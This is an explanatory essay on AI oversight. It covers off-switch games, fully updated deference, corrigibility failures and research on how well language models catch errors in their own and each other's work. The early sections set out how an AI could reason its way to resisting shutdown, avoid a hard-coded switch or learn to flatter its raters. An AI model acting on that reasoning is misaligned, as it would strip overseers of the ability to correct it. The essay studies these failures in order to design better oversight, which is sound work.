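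Communicating everything is much harder when the AI's evidence is a thousand-page proof than when the message is a single word. Garber and colleagues show that giving the human only some of the missing information can make the AI defer less often. In a variation of the example, the user at first sees only whether her version number starts with a 1 or a 2, and in the best plan the AI asks about every piece of code. When she can see the full number, the best plan has the AI run one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33 even though she decides less often, so how often an AI defers is a poor measure of how well the oversight works.

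Garber and colleagues add that the payoffs in such a model may not include everything people care about. A user might want a say in what happens to her files even if the AI would choose slightly better without her.

### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game also assumes, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, that the AI can learn about the human's preferences only by waiting for her decision. If the AI had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and decide for itself.

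Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, developed this into the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose the AI isn't sure which of several goals is right, but believes that people know and that their behaviour reveals it. When an overseer reaches for the off switch, the AI concludes that it is probably pursuing the wrong goal and that people would be better off if it were shut down. At this stage, it has a good reason to let her press the switch.

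But the AI has a better option: it can keep running and study people until it knows which goal is right, then pursue that goal more effectively than they could. Once it has learned everything it can from them, it gains no new information from their objections. An AI that expects to reach this point also has a reason to avoid being shut down today, since a shutdown would stop it from finishing its study and acting on the result.

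In the veto example, deferring to a human who errs 30% of the time gives an average value of 5.15 per action. An AI that had studied her closely enough to know the value of every action would carry out the good ones, skip the harmful ones and average 9.5. If it kept deferring to her, the average would be 4.35 lower.

Making the AI believe that human behaviour reveals nothing about the right goal doesn't help. It would no longer have a reason to resist shutdown while it studies people, but it would also have no reason to pay attention when someone tries to switch it off.

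*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) reaches a similar result in a model where a human gives a series of orders and an AI infers her preferences from them. If the AI's model of her is right, acting on the inferred preferences is on average at least as good as obeying every order, and better if she sometimes makes mistakes. As the AI learns more, it comes to follow her orders only when they are the best choice, so if 70% of them are, it ends up obeying about 70%.

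If the AI really has learned what its overseer wants, a good assistant in its place would not follow a correction that conflicts with that. A passenger who tells a taxi driver to turn left for the airport, when the airport is to the right, would rather the driver turned right. The problem of fully updated deference is dangerous because an AI can finish learning and still be wrong about what the overseer wants.

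### When the AI's model of people is wrong

An AI can learn only what its model can represent. Suppose an AI that plans journeys assumes people care only about price and speed. A traveller who gets seasick keeps rejecting the ferry, which is cheaper and faster than the train. The AI can't represent seasickness, so it can explain her choice only as a mistake. More observations won't correct this, and they may make the AI more confident that she is bad at choosing.

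Milli and colleagues simulated an AI that chose among ten actions and estimated how much the human cared about each of several features. If the AI considered irrelevant features as well as the right ones, it was more obedient than it needed to be but still did better than an AI that obeyed every order. If it left out features that mattered to the human, it could do worse than the obedient AI. It also obeyed less often than it should have, even though the missing features made correction more necessary.

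As a safeguard, they suggest that the AI obey the first few orders regardless and check whether each one could be justified under its model. If too many seem unjustifiable, the AI concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. In a simulation with a trial period of ten orders, this improved the results of an AI whose model was missing features. When no features were missing, it did not worsen the AI's later results.

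*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a fault that this test would not detect. Suppose the AI can't distinguish two actions, a better one and a worse one, and always performs the worse one when it tries to do either. It watches the human choose the better action every time and believes it has predicted her perfectly. It passes the test, starts acting for itself and performs the worse action from then on. If the better action was to shut down, the AI would never shut down.

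Carey also shows that uncertainty about human preferences isn't enough to make an AI accept correction if the AI is uncertain about the wrong thing. In his main example, an AI chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 − 52θ, where θ describes the human's preferences and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky option is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the AI calculate 2 + 52θ instead.

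The faulty AI is uncertain about θ, as it should be according to the theory. But it thinks the risky option is worth either 2 or 54, so it prefers that option to the safe one whatever θ is, and nothing the human says can change its choice. The human loses 50 in 5% of cases, which is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so she can expect to lose overall whatever orders she gives. An off switch doesn't help if the AI can decide whether to obey it, because the AI thinks shutting down is worth 0 and carrying on is worth at least 2.

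A hard-coded off switch, which the AI can't overrule, does help. The human orders the safe option and shuts the AI down if it takes the risky path anyway. A working AI then scores 1 and a faulty one scores 0, for an average of 0.9.

These papers disagree less than a survey of the field, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), implies. The survey presents them as two sides of a debate about whether ignoring a fallible human's shutdown command is a feature, as Milli and colleagues suggest, or a bug, as Carey argues. But Milli and colleagues prove their result for an AI whose model is right, and Carey doubts that anyone will build one. Milli and colleagues also recommend that AIs err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

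The AI in our veto example does worse if it ignores this advice. Suppose it believes that only 0.1% of its actions are harmful when the true figure is 5%. It will reject any overseer who errs more than 1% of the time. If it rejects one who errs 20% of the time, the average value will be 4.5 instead of the 6.6 it would get by accepting that overseer.

### Keeping the switch working

Hard-coding an off switch solves the problem only if the AI can't avoid the switch. In another version of Carey's game, the AI can reach its goal by a route where the off switch doesn't work. The faulty AI takes that route, and the human expects to lose again.

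One possible remedy is to give the AI a large reward for shutting down, but then a working AI will shut down too, which makes it useless. Another remedy is to compensate the AI for exactly what it would lose by shutting down, so that it has no preference. In Carey's game, this works if avoiding the switch leaves the AI even slightly worse off. If avoiding it brings even a small benefit, perhaps because the AI can use the switch's hardware for something else, the faulty AI avoids it and the loss returns.

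Carey concludes that the shutdown mechanism should be a small, separate module that is simple enough for people to verify. It should work even if the programmers have made serious mistakes elsewhere, and the AI should have a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't describe one.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also separates safety from the AI's main task. It proves that no single reward can meet all the standard conditions for accepting correction if the AI can tamper with its own reward. It instead proposes several rewards in a strict order of priority, so that the AI considers its task only after it has satisfied the safety rewards. No amount of success at the task could then make up for disabling the off switch. Developers would still have to specify the safety rewards correctly, but that may be easier than specifying everything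 people value.

### Does the overseer have to be accurate?

A more general argument for accepting oversight is that nobody can yet verify that training has given an AI the values its developers intended. If it hasn't, correction could prevent serious harm. An AI can't be sure its own values are the intended ones, so it should accept correction even though the overseer will sometimes block good actions.

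We can test this argument by reinterpreting the veto example. Suppose 95% of AIs trained in a certain way have good values and propose actions worth +10, while 5% have flawed values and propose actions worth −100. An overseer who is wrong 30% of the time is still worth having, because the calculation is the same as before.

But an AI with flawed values won't discover this by examining its proposals, because it will judge them by the same values. It may be 99.9% confident that each one is good. To see why it needs an overseer, it has to set that confidence aside and use the 5% figure, which comes from the record of AIs trained the same way. Similarly, under Christensen's Independence principle, we should judge a critic without relying on the reasoning in dispute.

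The table compares four overseers over 1,000 proposals, each from a different AI trained in this way.

| Overseer | Harmful actions blocked, of 50 | Good actions blocked, of 950 | Overseer's accuracy | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 95% | 4.5 |
| Errs equally often on good and harmful actions | 35 | 285 | 70% | 5.15 |
| Misses most of the harm that flawed values cause | 5 | 255 | 70% | 2.45 |
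| Tosses a coin | 25 | 475 | 50% | 2.25 |

The argument doesn't depend on the overseer's overall accuracy. The most accurate overseer in the table adds nothing, and of the two who are right 70% of the time, one helps and the other is worse than having no overseer.

The overseer also has to block harmful actions more often than good ones, since even a coin flip is independent of the flaws in training. At these stakes, it must be at least 1.9 times as likely to block a harmful action as a good one. An overseer who seldom intervenes can meet this standard while missing most of the harm. For example, one who blocks 10% of harmful actions and 1% of good ones raises the average value from 4.5 to 4.9.

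Human overseers may be less independent of training than they seem, because people's judgements often shape the AI's values. If the people who rated an AI's answers preferred flattering ones, the AI may have learned to flatter. The same people are then unlikely to object to flattery when they oversee the AI, and would resemble the overseer in the third row. An overseer who took no part in the training, or who looks at the results of the AI's actions instead of its explanations, is more likely to notice the flattery.

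In some cases the overseer hardly needs to judge the action. In the strategy that works in Carey's game, the human gives the same two orders whatever her preferences. She orders the safe option, then a shutdown that takes effect only if the AI has disobeyed. The strategy relies on the shutdown mechanism not having the fault that affects the rest of the AI.

Another difficulty is that the argument depends on the AI wanting to avoid harm. An AI with badly flawed values may not care about the harm an overseer could prevent. It would then accept correction only if its developers had made it do so despite the flaw, for example through a separate module or set of rewards.

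The AI also has to keep accepting correction over time. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes Yudkowsky's original idea as an AI that "somehow understands that it may be flawed" and keeps this understanding as it learns. If an AI consults its overseer only when it thinks she knows more, it will eventually stop consulting her. The essay compares lasting doubt to that of someone who follows moral rules even when breaking one seems to promise a better result. Such a person must never fully trust their own judgement about exceptions. The essay argues that this permanent doubt is easy to build into a toy model but hard to build into an AI that has to become confident about many other things.

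The doubt about the AI's values doesn't have to be permanent, as long as the AI can't remove it by its own reasoning. Developers could test many AIs trained in the same way to find out how often their values are flawed. If careful tests reduced the estimate from 5% to 0.1%, and the loss from a harmful action were still only 100, an overseer who was wrong 20% of the time would do more harm than good, and the AI would no longer have this reason to give her a veto. The tests would have to detect flaws that the AIs might be able to hide, and the testers would need some way to recognise a harmful action that looked good to the AI.

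## Do AI models catch errors in their own work, or only in that of others?

An AI can review its own answers without outside help. This takes little extra work, and coding agents often do it before they hand over a program. But in the earlier example, self-review could catch at most 60% of the errors, because the rest came from a wrongly learned rule. Language models that review their own answers often catch a far smaller share.

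### Reviewing one's own answer

In the best-known early study, GPT-4 became less accurate when it reviewed its own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked models to answer a question, look for problems in their answer and then answer again. GPT-4 at first solved 95.5% of a sample of 200 grade-school maths problems. It solved 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after a second, so its errors rose from 9 to 22.

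Other researchers had reported gains from self-review, but Huang and colleagues traced several of these to the design of the experiments. Some experiments used the answer key to stop the review once the answer was right, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. With that help, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%. In another experiment, a writing task, the review prompt contained instructions that were missing from the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues added them to the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8%, and self-review lowered the score to 75.1%.

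Those models are three years old, and later results are better. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that *Self-Refine*, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, raised average scores on six benchmarks by 1 to 22 percentage points. The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the models started at 18.6%. Guessing would score 25% on questions with four options, so a poor first prompt may again explain part of that gain.

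*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including versions of Gemini Pro that reason at length before they answer. For four of the results, the table shows the share of wrong answers that the review corrected and the share of right answers that it made wrong.

| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right after review |
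|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical formulas | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, open-answer reasoning | 80.9% | 9% | 0.5% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert-level questions | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 35.4% |

Haiku did well on the formulas because it could test a proposed solution by substituting it back in. On the multiple-choice questions, which seldom allow such a test, it changed slightly more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

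When reviewing its own answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro spoiled a larger share of its right answers than it corrected of its wrong ones. Its score still rose a little because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At those rates, a decision-maker that is right 95% of the time would correct 8 errors per 1,000 questions and introduce about 260. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which started from a much higher score, spoiled a far smaller share of its right answers but corrected only 9% of its errors. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may already correct themselves while they reason, which leaves fewer errors for a review to fix.

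They didn't compare self-review with asking the same question again, so some of the gains may come from a second attempt rather than from the review.

### Random slips and systematic errors

The natural way to remove a model's random slips is to ask it again. In a method called self-consistency, a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is used. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 got 76.7% of a set of maths problems right with a single answer and 88.2% with a vote among nine, so voting removed about half of the errors. Voting was also more accurate than a debate between copies of the model that used the same number of answers.

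Taking a majority vote over a model's repeated attempts helps only on questions the model usually gets right. If it answers a yes/no question correctly 70% of the time, the majority of nine attempts is right 90% of the time. If it answers correctly only 30% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to 10%.

A model sometimes makes the same error almost every time it is asked the same question. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked GPT-4o nine multiple-choice questions 1,200 times each, with the options in random order. Bradley withheld the passages that the questions were about, so the model had to guess. On three of the questions, it still picked the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

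*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates two kinds of error in rough numerical estimates. The errors in two estimates by the same model had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91, depending on the set of questions, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for two different models. Subtracting the model's average error on each question almost eliminated the correlation between its repeated answers. So each error has a random part, which averaging removes, and a part specific to the question, which recurs each time the model answers.

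Averaging any number of estimates from one model, whose errors correlate at 0.91, leaves at least 91% of the error variance, by the variance formula for panels of judges. With different models, whose errors correlate at 0.59, at least 59% would remain. A second model is a better check than a second attempt, but in this study the models shared most of the error.

Systematic errors can also get into the tests that an agent writes for itself. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed programs by coding agents for finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures behave under load. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and the agent's own reference calculation shared an unchecked assumption or error, so the two could agree even though both were wrong. The study looked only at failures, so we don't know how many errors the agents' checks had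 caught earlier.

### The same error in someone else's message

A model may also miss an error in its own work that it would notice elsewhere. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors in two places, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

1 − (success rate with the error in its own reply) / (success rate with the error in the user's message).

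If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user makes the error, but only 28% of the time when the error is in its own reply, its accuracy drops by 65%. This relative drop is called the model's blind spot, and it averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Those models had the knowledge to correct many of the errors they left in their own replies.

A small prompt was often enough to get the models to correct their own errors. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The ordinary conversations that developers use for training rarely contain words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while examples written by reasoning models often do.

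These were mostly errors that Tsui had planted. When models saw their own real errors presented as someone else's, they caught only 4% to 11%. They may lack the knowledge to recognise the rest, whoever makes them. As with Ghanem's planted errors, good results on artificial mistakes can be a poor guide to how well a model catches its own.

The setting of a review matters for newer models too. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied how 10 models, up to GPT-5, rated their own work. In one test, the models rated code changes they had written. In a new conversation, their ratings would rank a working change above a failing one in 99% of random pairs. When they rated a change in the same reply that contained it, the figure fell to 89%, mainly because they rated failing changes too highly. Merely telling a model that it had written the code did not have this effect.

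Developers can avoid much of this problem by starting the review in a new conversation, although that won't expose a wrongly learned rule.

### Verifier gain

To find out whether another model does better, we need a measure of how much a check improves the final answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, propose one for systems in which the decision-maker tries again until the checker accepts an answer:

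verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − decision-maker's accuracy.

When the independent 80% accurate checker reviews 1,000 answers from our 95% accurate decision-maker, it accepts 770, of which 760 (98.7%) are correct, a gain of 3.7 percentage points. The noisy copy of the decision-maker is also 80% accurate, but it gives no gain because the answers it accepts are no more accurate than the ones it rejects.

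Overriding the decision-maker with the weaker checker's verdicts raised the error rate to 20%, but the checker can still help if the decision-maker responds to its objections by making a new attempt. A false alarm then only adds the time for another attempt, provided that the new attempt is usually right.

But the measure is calculated as if every attempt were a fresh draw from the same mixture of right and wrong answers, which suits random errors. If all 50 errors are systematic, the decision-maker will repeat them however often the checker rejects them, and its error rate will stay at 5%. Lu and colleagues tested the measure by letting 12 models check one another's answers, with up to ten attempts per question. Pairs with a higher verifier gain tended to improve more, so the measure is useful for comparing checkers even if it overstates the improvement on questions that a model always gets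 wrong.

### Checking one's own family and others

The full study covered 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The models answered questions from nine benchmarks, which ranged from Sudoku and matrix multiplication to mathematics, science and common sense. Each checker reviewed its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from models in other families. A family here is a series such as Llama3 or Qwen3, with base models counted separately from their further-trained versions.

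The gains were largest when a model checked answers from other model families and smallest when it checked its own. More accurate models were no better than weaker ones at improving their own answers. They were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept those from other families.

Lu and colleagues think this is partly because reasoning models check their work without being asked. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5. Llama3 and Qwen2.5 still gained something from a separate self-review, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained almost nothing. If a model has already looked for errors, the remaining ones are those it missed, and it is likely to miss them again.

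Their comparison of models before and after training for reasoning fits this explanation. The training raised Qwen3's accuracy by 35 points on average and made it better at checking answers from other model families, but also more likely to accept its own wrong answers. But counting phrases is a crude test, since a model can write "let me check" without checking anything.

Similarity between models also seems to matter. Lu and colleagues found that checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose written solutions resembled their own. This held even when the two models came from different families, so using a checker from another family is again only a rough sign that the check will be useful.

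Part of the pattern may come from how the results were averaged. A strong model reviews strong answers when it checks itself, but many weak ones when it checks other families. Weak answers give a checker more errors to filter out, and those errors may be easier to spot. The same 80% checker that adds 3.7 points to a 95% accurate decision-maker would add about 26 points to one that is right 60% of the time. The averages therefore don't measure how much a weaker model from another family would help a stronger one.

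### How often do models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first leaderboard, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the second, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

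We can use such a figure to work out how many errors a checker would miss. Suppose the checker answers each question itself and objects if its answer differs from the decision-maker's. It misses an error only if it chooses the same wrong option, so

miss rate = (chance that the checker is also wrong) × (chance that both choose the same wrong option).

If the checker is wrong on half of the questions the decision-maker gets wrong, and picks the same option 60% of the time when both are wrong, it misses 30% of the decision-maker's errors. If it chose at random among three wrong options in those cases, it would miss 17%. A checker that doesn't know the right answer can still raise a justified objection, as long as it picks a different wrong option.

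More accurate models were more alike in their mistakes, even when they had different developers and designs. On the first leaderboard, two models from the same company chose the same wrong option about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs did. When one model in a pair was one standard deviation more accurate, the two chose the same wrong option about 5 points more often.

Models sometimes choose the same wrong answer because it is tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers should account for how attractive each wrong option is when they calculate how much agreement to expect, instead of assuming that models choose among wrong options at random. This would help explain why two models agree, but it wouldn't help someone relying on them, because a checker that chooses the same wrong answer misses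 the error whatever the reason.

The answer key can also be wrong. Bradley found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. Six of those questions had a faulty key or more than one correct option. Such cases are probably a small part of the total. In the study of numerical estimates, removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the shared error by only about 5%.

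Shared mistakes make a majority vote less reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Giving every model an equal vote is part of the problem, as it was for groups of people with unequal abilities, but better weights can't correct the vote when nearly all the models make the same mistake.

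### A measure of similarity that allows for chance

Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

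The observed agreement on a question is the chance that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. It equals the product of the two models' probabilities for each option, added up over all the options. The measure uses the average over all questions.

The expected agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and every question has m options, it is

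a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1).

The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and choose the same wrong option. For example, two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on 65.3% of them if the models were independent. If they actually agree on 75%, their CAPA is (75 − 65.3)/(100 − 65.3), or 0.28. CAPA is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always give the same answers with certainty.

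When one model is much weaker than the other, a check can be useless even if CAPA is moderate. For example, if the decision-maker is right on 95% of yes/no questions and the checker on 80%, CAPA is −0.09 when the checker catches all of the decision-maker's errors, 0 when it catches 80% of them, and 0.35 when it catches none. The gap in accuracy makes 0.35 the highest possible value for this pair, whereas two equally accurate models with the same CAPA would still have plenty of differences.

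### Judges that prefer models like themselves

Goel and colleagues then tested whether models judge similar models more leniently. Nine models, working without an answer key, judged the free-text answers that 39 models gave to thousands of difficult questions. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84.

A large Qwen2.5 model, acting as a judge, rated a small Qwen2.5 model above a large Llama model, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions. The judge marked 71% of the small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of the Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

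The correlation of 0.84 between a model's similarity to the judge and its score arises partly because better models deserve higher scores and also resemble good judges more closely. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. They compare this bias to that of recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. It may also have a simpler cause, since a judge that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer correct in any model's work.

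Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves for this reason. Judges also underrate more accurate models, because a judge that doesn't know the right answer marks it as wrong. A weaker model that checks a stronger one raises false alarms in this way.

### Learning from a supervisor that differs

Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another. In weak-to-strong training, a small model labels examples and a larger one learns from those labels. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, Goel and colleagues found that the larger model improved more when the two were less similar before training. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy.

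The small models had first been trained on the tasks, so they started out about 4 percentage points more accurate than the larger ones. After learning from the small models, the larger models gained 7.4 points, which made them more accurate than the small ones.

To see where this came from, Goel and colleagues also trained the larger models on the correct labels. The larger model that had learned from the small one was right on 42% of the questions that the small model got right and the model trained on correct labels got wrong, so it must have learned something the small model knew. It was right on 72% of the questions that the small model got wrong and the model trained on correct labels got right, so it had not simply copied the small model's mistakes.

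### Do better models make better checkers?

The evidence so far seems to conflict on how well AI models catch each other's errors. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Kim and colleagues also found this pattern, which should make models worse at checking each other. But Lu and colleagues found that stronger models are better at checking the work of models from other families.

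A newer checker can make mistakes more like the decision-maker's and still miss fewer of the decision-maker's errors, because the miss rate also depends on how often the checker is wrong. Suppose that an old checker is wrong on 70% of the questions the decision-maker gets wrong and, when wrong, chooses the same option 40% of the time. It misses 28% of the errors. A newer checker is wrong on only 30% of those questions but, when wrong, chooses the same option 70% of the time, so it misses 21%.

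Now suppose the decision-maker also improves and no longer makes the errors that were easy to catch. If the new checker is wrong on 70% of the questions the decision-maker still gets wrong, and in those cases still chooses the same wrong option 70% of the time, it misses 49% of the remaining errors. These errors are more often ones the checker would also make, although the checker itself has not become worse.

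The studies also paired models differently. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability, while Lu and colleagues averaged over decision-makers of very different abilities. To reconcile the findings, researchers would have to have several checkers review the same answers from one decision-maker. Some checkers should be equally accurate but from different model families, and others should be from the same family but differ in accuracy. Repeating the test with a stronger decision-maker would show whether the catch rate falls as both decision-maker and checker improve. Each check should also be compared with a vote among the decision-maker's own repeated answers, using the same amount of compute, because voting already removes random errors.

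### Tests on frontier models

Most of these studies used models that are now old or small. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included three recent models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, as judges of which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs, the three were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were about as alike in their errors as three Gemini models.

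Smaller open-weight models were right only 66% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of frontier judges. Controlling for how hard the open models found each pair barely changed the correlation between frontier judges' errors, so the frontier judges' shared errors were not simply on pairs that smaller models find hard.

We can use these averages to estimate how well each kind of judge would check a frontier judge. If two judges have error rates e and q, and the correlation between their errors is r, both are wrong on a share

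eq + r √(e(1 − e) q(1 − q))

of the comparisons. The table applies this to a decision-maker that errs on 80 of 1,000 comparisons.

| Checker | Errors caught, of 80 | False alarms, of 920 | Share of objections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another frontier judge (92% accurate, correlation 0.56) | 32 | 32 | 50% |
| The same, if its errors were independent | 74 | 74 | 50% |
| Open-weight judge (66% accurate, correlation 0.07) | 44 | 304 | 13% |

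By this estimate, the much weaker open-weight judge catches more errors than the other frontier judge, 55% against 40%, but it also objects to almost ten times as many correct answers. Someone who examined every dispute would go through 348 cases to find 44 errors with the open-weight judge, and 64 to find 32 with the frontier judge. The open-weight judge is better only if examining a case takes little effort or missing the 12 extra errors would do serious harm.

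Hossain and colleagues also combined judges by majority vote. Six frontier judges together were right on 90.0% of the pairs, and adding five open-weight judges raised this to 91.5%. On another 300 pairs, about safety, the same addition raised accuracy from 67.3% to 71.3%. Some of the gain may come from breaking ties, which the study counted as wrong and which can't happen with eleven judges. On the first set of pairs, a vote among only the three most accurate judges did better, at 93.3%.

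How much frontier models' errors overlap also depends on the task. In *ToolGate* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 478 hard scientific questions without the software they would normally need. Opus failed on 73% of the questions that GPT-5.4 failed and 57% of those GPT-5.4 solved, a correlation of about 0.15 between their failures. Guessing may partly explain why the correlation is low, because guesses are often random.

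*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), by contrast, reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting events. Part of that correlation may come from events that nobody could have foreseen, which give every forecaster a similar error. But the study cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, who face the same surprises.

None of these tests on frontier models measured whether a stronger model's final answers improved when a weaker model checked them. The closest evidence concerns mathematical proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller open models came within about 10% of frontier models in balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to correct and flawed proofs. But the smaller models accepted flawed proofs considerably more often.

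## How can a checker catch errors in work it could not have done?

Many of the checkers in these experiments answered the question themselves and compared answers. Such a checker can't reliably object to an answer it couldn't have found. But for some tasks, testing an answer takes a different and much easier skill than finding it.

### Finding an answer and testing it

Suppose we want to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to give 8,051. The obvious method is to divide 8,051 by each prime number in turn until one goes in exactly, which happens at the 23rd prime, 83. Checking the answer, 83 and 97, takes only one multiplication. A child who has never heard of prime numbers could do that, and would catch every wrong answer without rejecting a correct one.

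The gap between multiplying and factoring widens as the numbers grow. Multiplying two 300-digit numbers by long multiplication takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer does in an instant. If the two numbers are well-chosen primes, nobody knows how to recover them from their product on an ordinary computer within a human lifetime.

However, the child can't use multiplication to check a claim that 8,051 has no such factors, because there is nothing to multiply. Similarly, one failing input is enough to show that a program has a bug, but showing that it has none is harder.

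In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), the AI researcher Jan Leike argues that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can choose between phones they could never build. He also mentions that computer scientists commonly believe some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find, though nobody has proved this, even for factoring.

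For other tasks, checking may be only slightly easier than doing the work. To check a 30-year plan for a city's water supply, someone has to predict rainfall, population and prices, which is much of the work of making the plan. Waiting to see whether the city runs short of water would test the plan, but too late to prevent a shortage. No simpler calculation can check a value judgement, such as whether households should pay more for water than farms, so a checker can do little except make the judgement again. Leike doubts that anyone has a good way to tell which economic policies are good. He thinks research on making AI safe is easier to evaluate than to produce, but he does not present this as an experimental result.

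### Programs that check other programs

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, applied the idea to software. A program checker examines one output of a program and decides whether to accept it. The definition, as UC Davis' *Lecture 10* gives it, has two conditions:

1. If the program is correct on every input, the checker always accepts its output.
2. If the program's output on a given input is wrong, the checker rejects it with very high probability.

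The definition doesn't specify what the checker must do when a program is right on this input but wrong on others. The checker can therefore raise a false alarm, but only for a program that has a fault somewhere.

Lecture notes from the University of Illinois describe a checker for matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and each entry in the product of two matrices combines a row of the first with a column of the second. For example, if the first matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the second has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a program returns 51 instead of 50.

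The checker picks a random list of 0s and 1s, say (1, 1). It multiplies the second matrix by this list and gets (11, 15). It then multiplies the first matrix by (11, 15) and gets (41, 93). Multiplying the program's answer by the original list gives (41, 94). A correct answer would also have given (41, 93), so the program has made a mistake.

With the list (1, 0), both routes give (19, 43) and the checker misses the error. But at least half of all possible lists expose any given error, because if two lists differ only in the position that corresponds to a wrong entry, the routes can't agree in that entry's row for both lists. After 20 random lists, a wrong answer has less than a one in a million chance of going undetected.

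For two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the school method takes a billion multiplications, while testing one list takes about three million. The checker stays simple even when the multiplication is done by a faster method, which, according to the UC Davis notes, makes the code more complicated and so perhaps more likely to contain bugs.

This checker also never rejects a correct product, unlike the 80% accurate one, so its objections are always justified, however rare the program's errors are.

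### Why the checker has to be faster

Running a program twice and comparing the outputs would miss any error the program makes every time. Blum and Kannan rule out this kind of check by requiring the checker to take substantially less time than the program as the inputs grow. Repeating the program's steps would take just as long, so the checker has to use a different method.

*Spot-Checkers* (Ergün, Kannan and colleagues, 1999) sets a stricter limit by requiring checkers to finish in much less time than it would take to read the whole input and output. If the correct output depends on every part of the input, no correct program for the task could run that fast, so the checker cannot work by doing the task itself.

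One of their checkers tests whether a program has sorted a list. Checking only whether randomly chosen neighbours are in order can miss serious errors. Suppose the program should have sorted the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 but put the second half before the first. Half of the numbers would have to move to fix the list, yet only one pair of neighbours is out of order.

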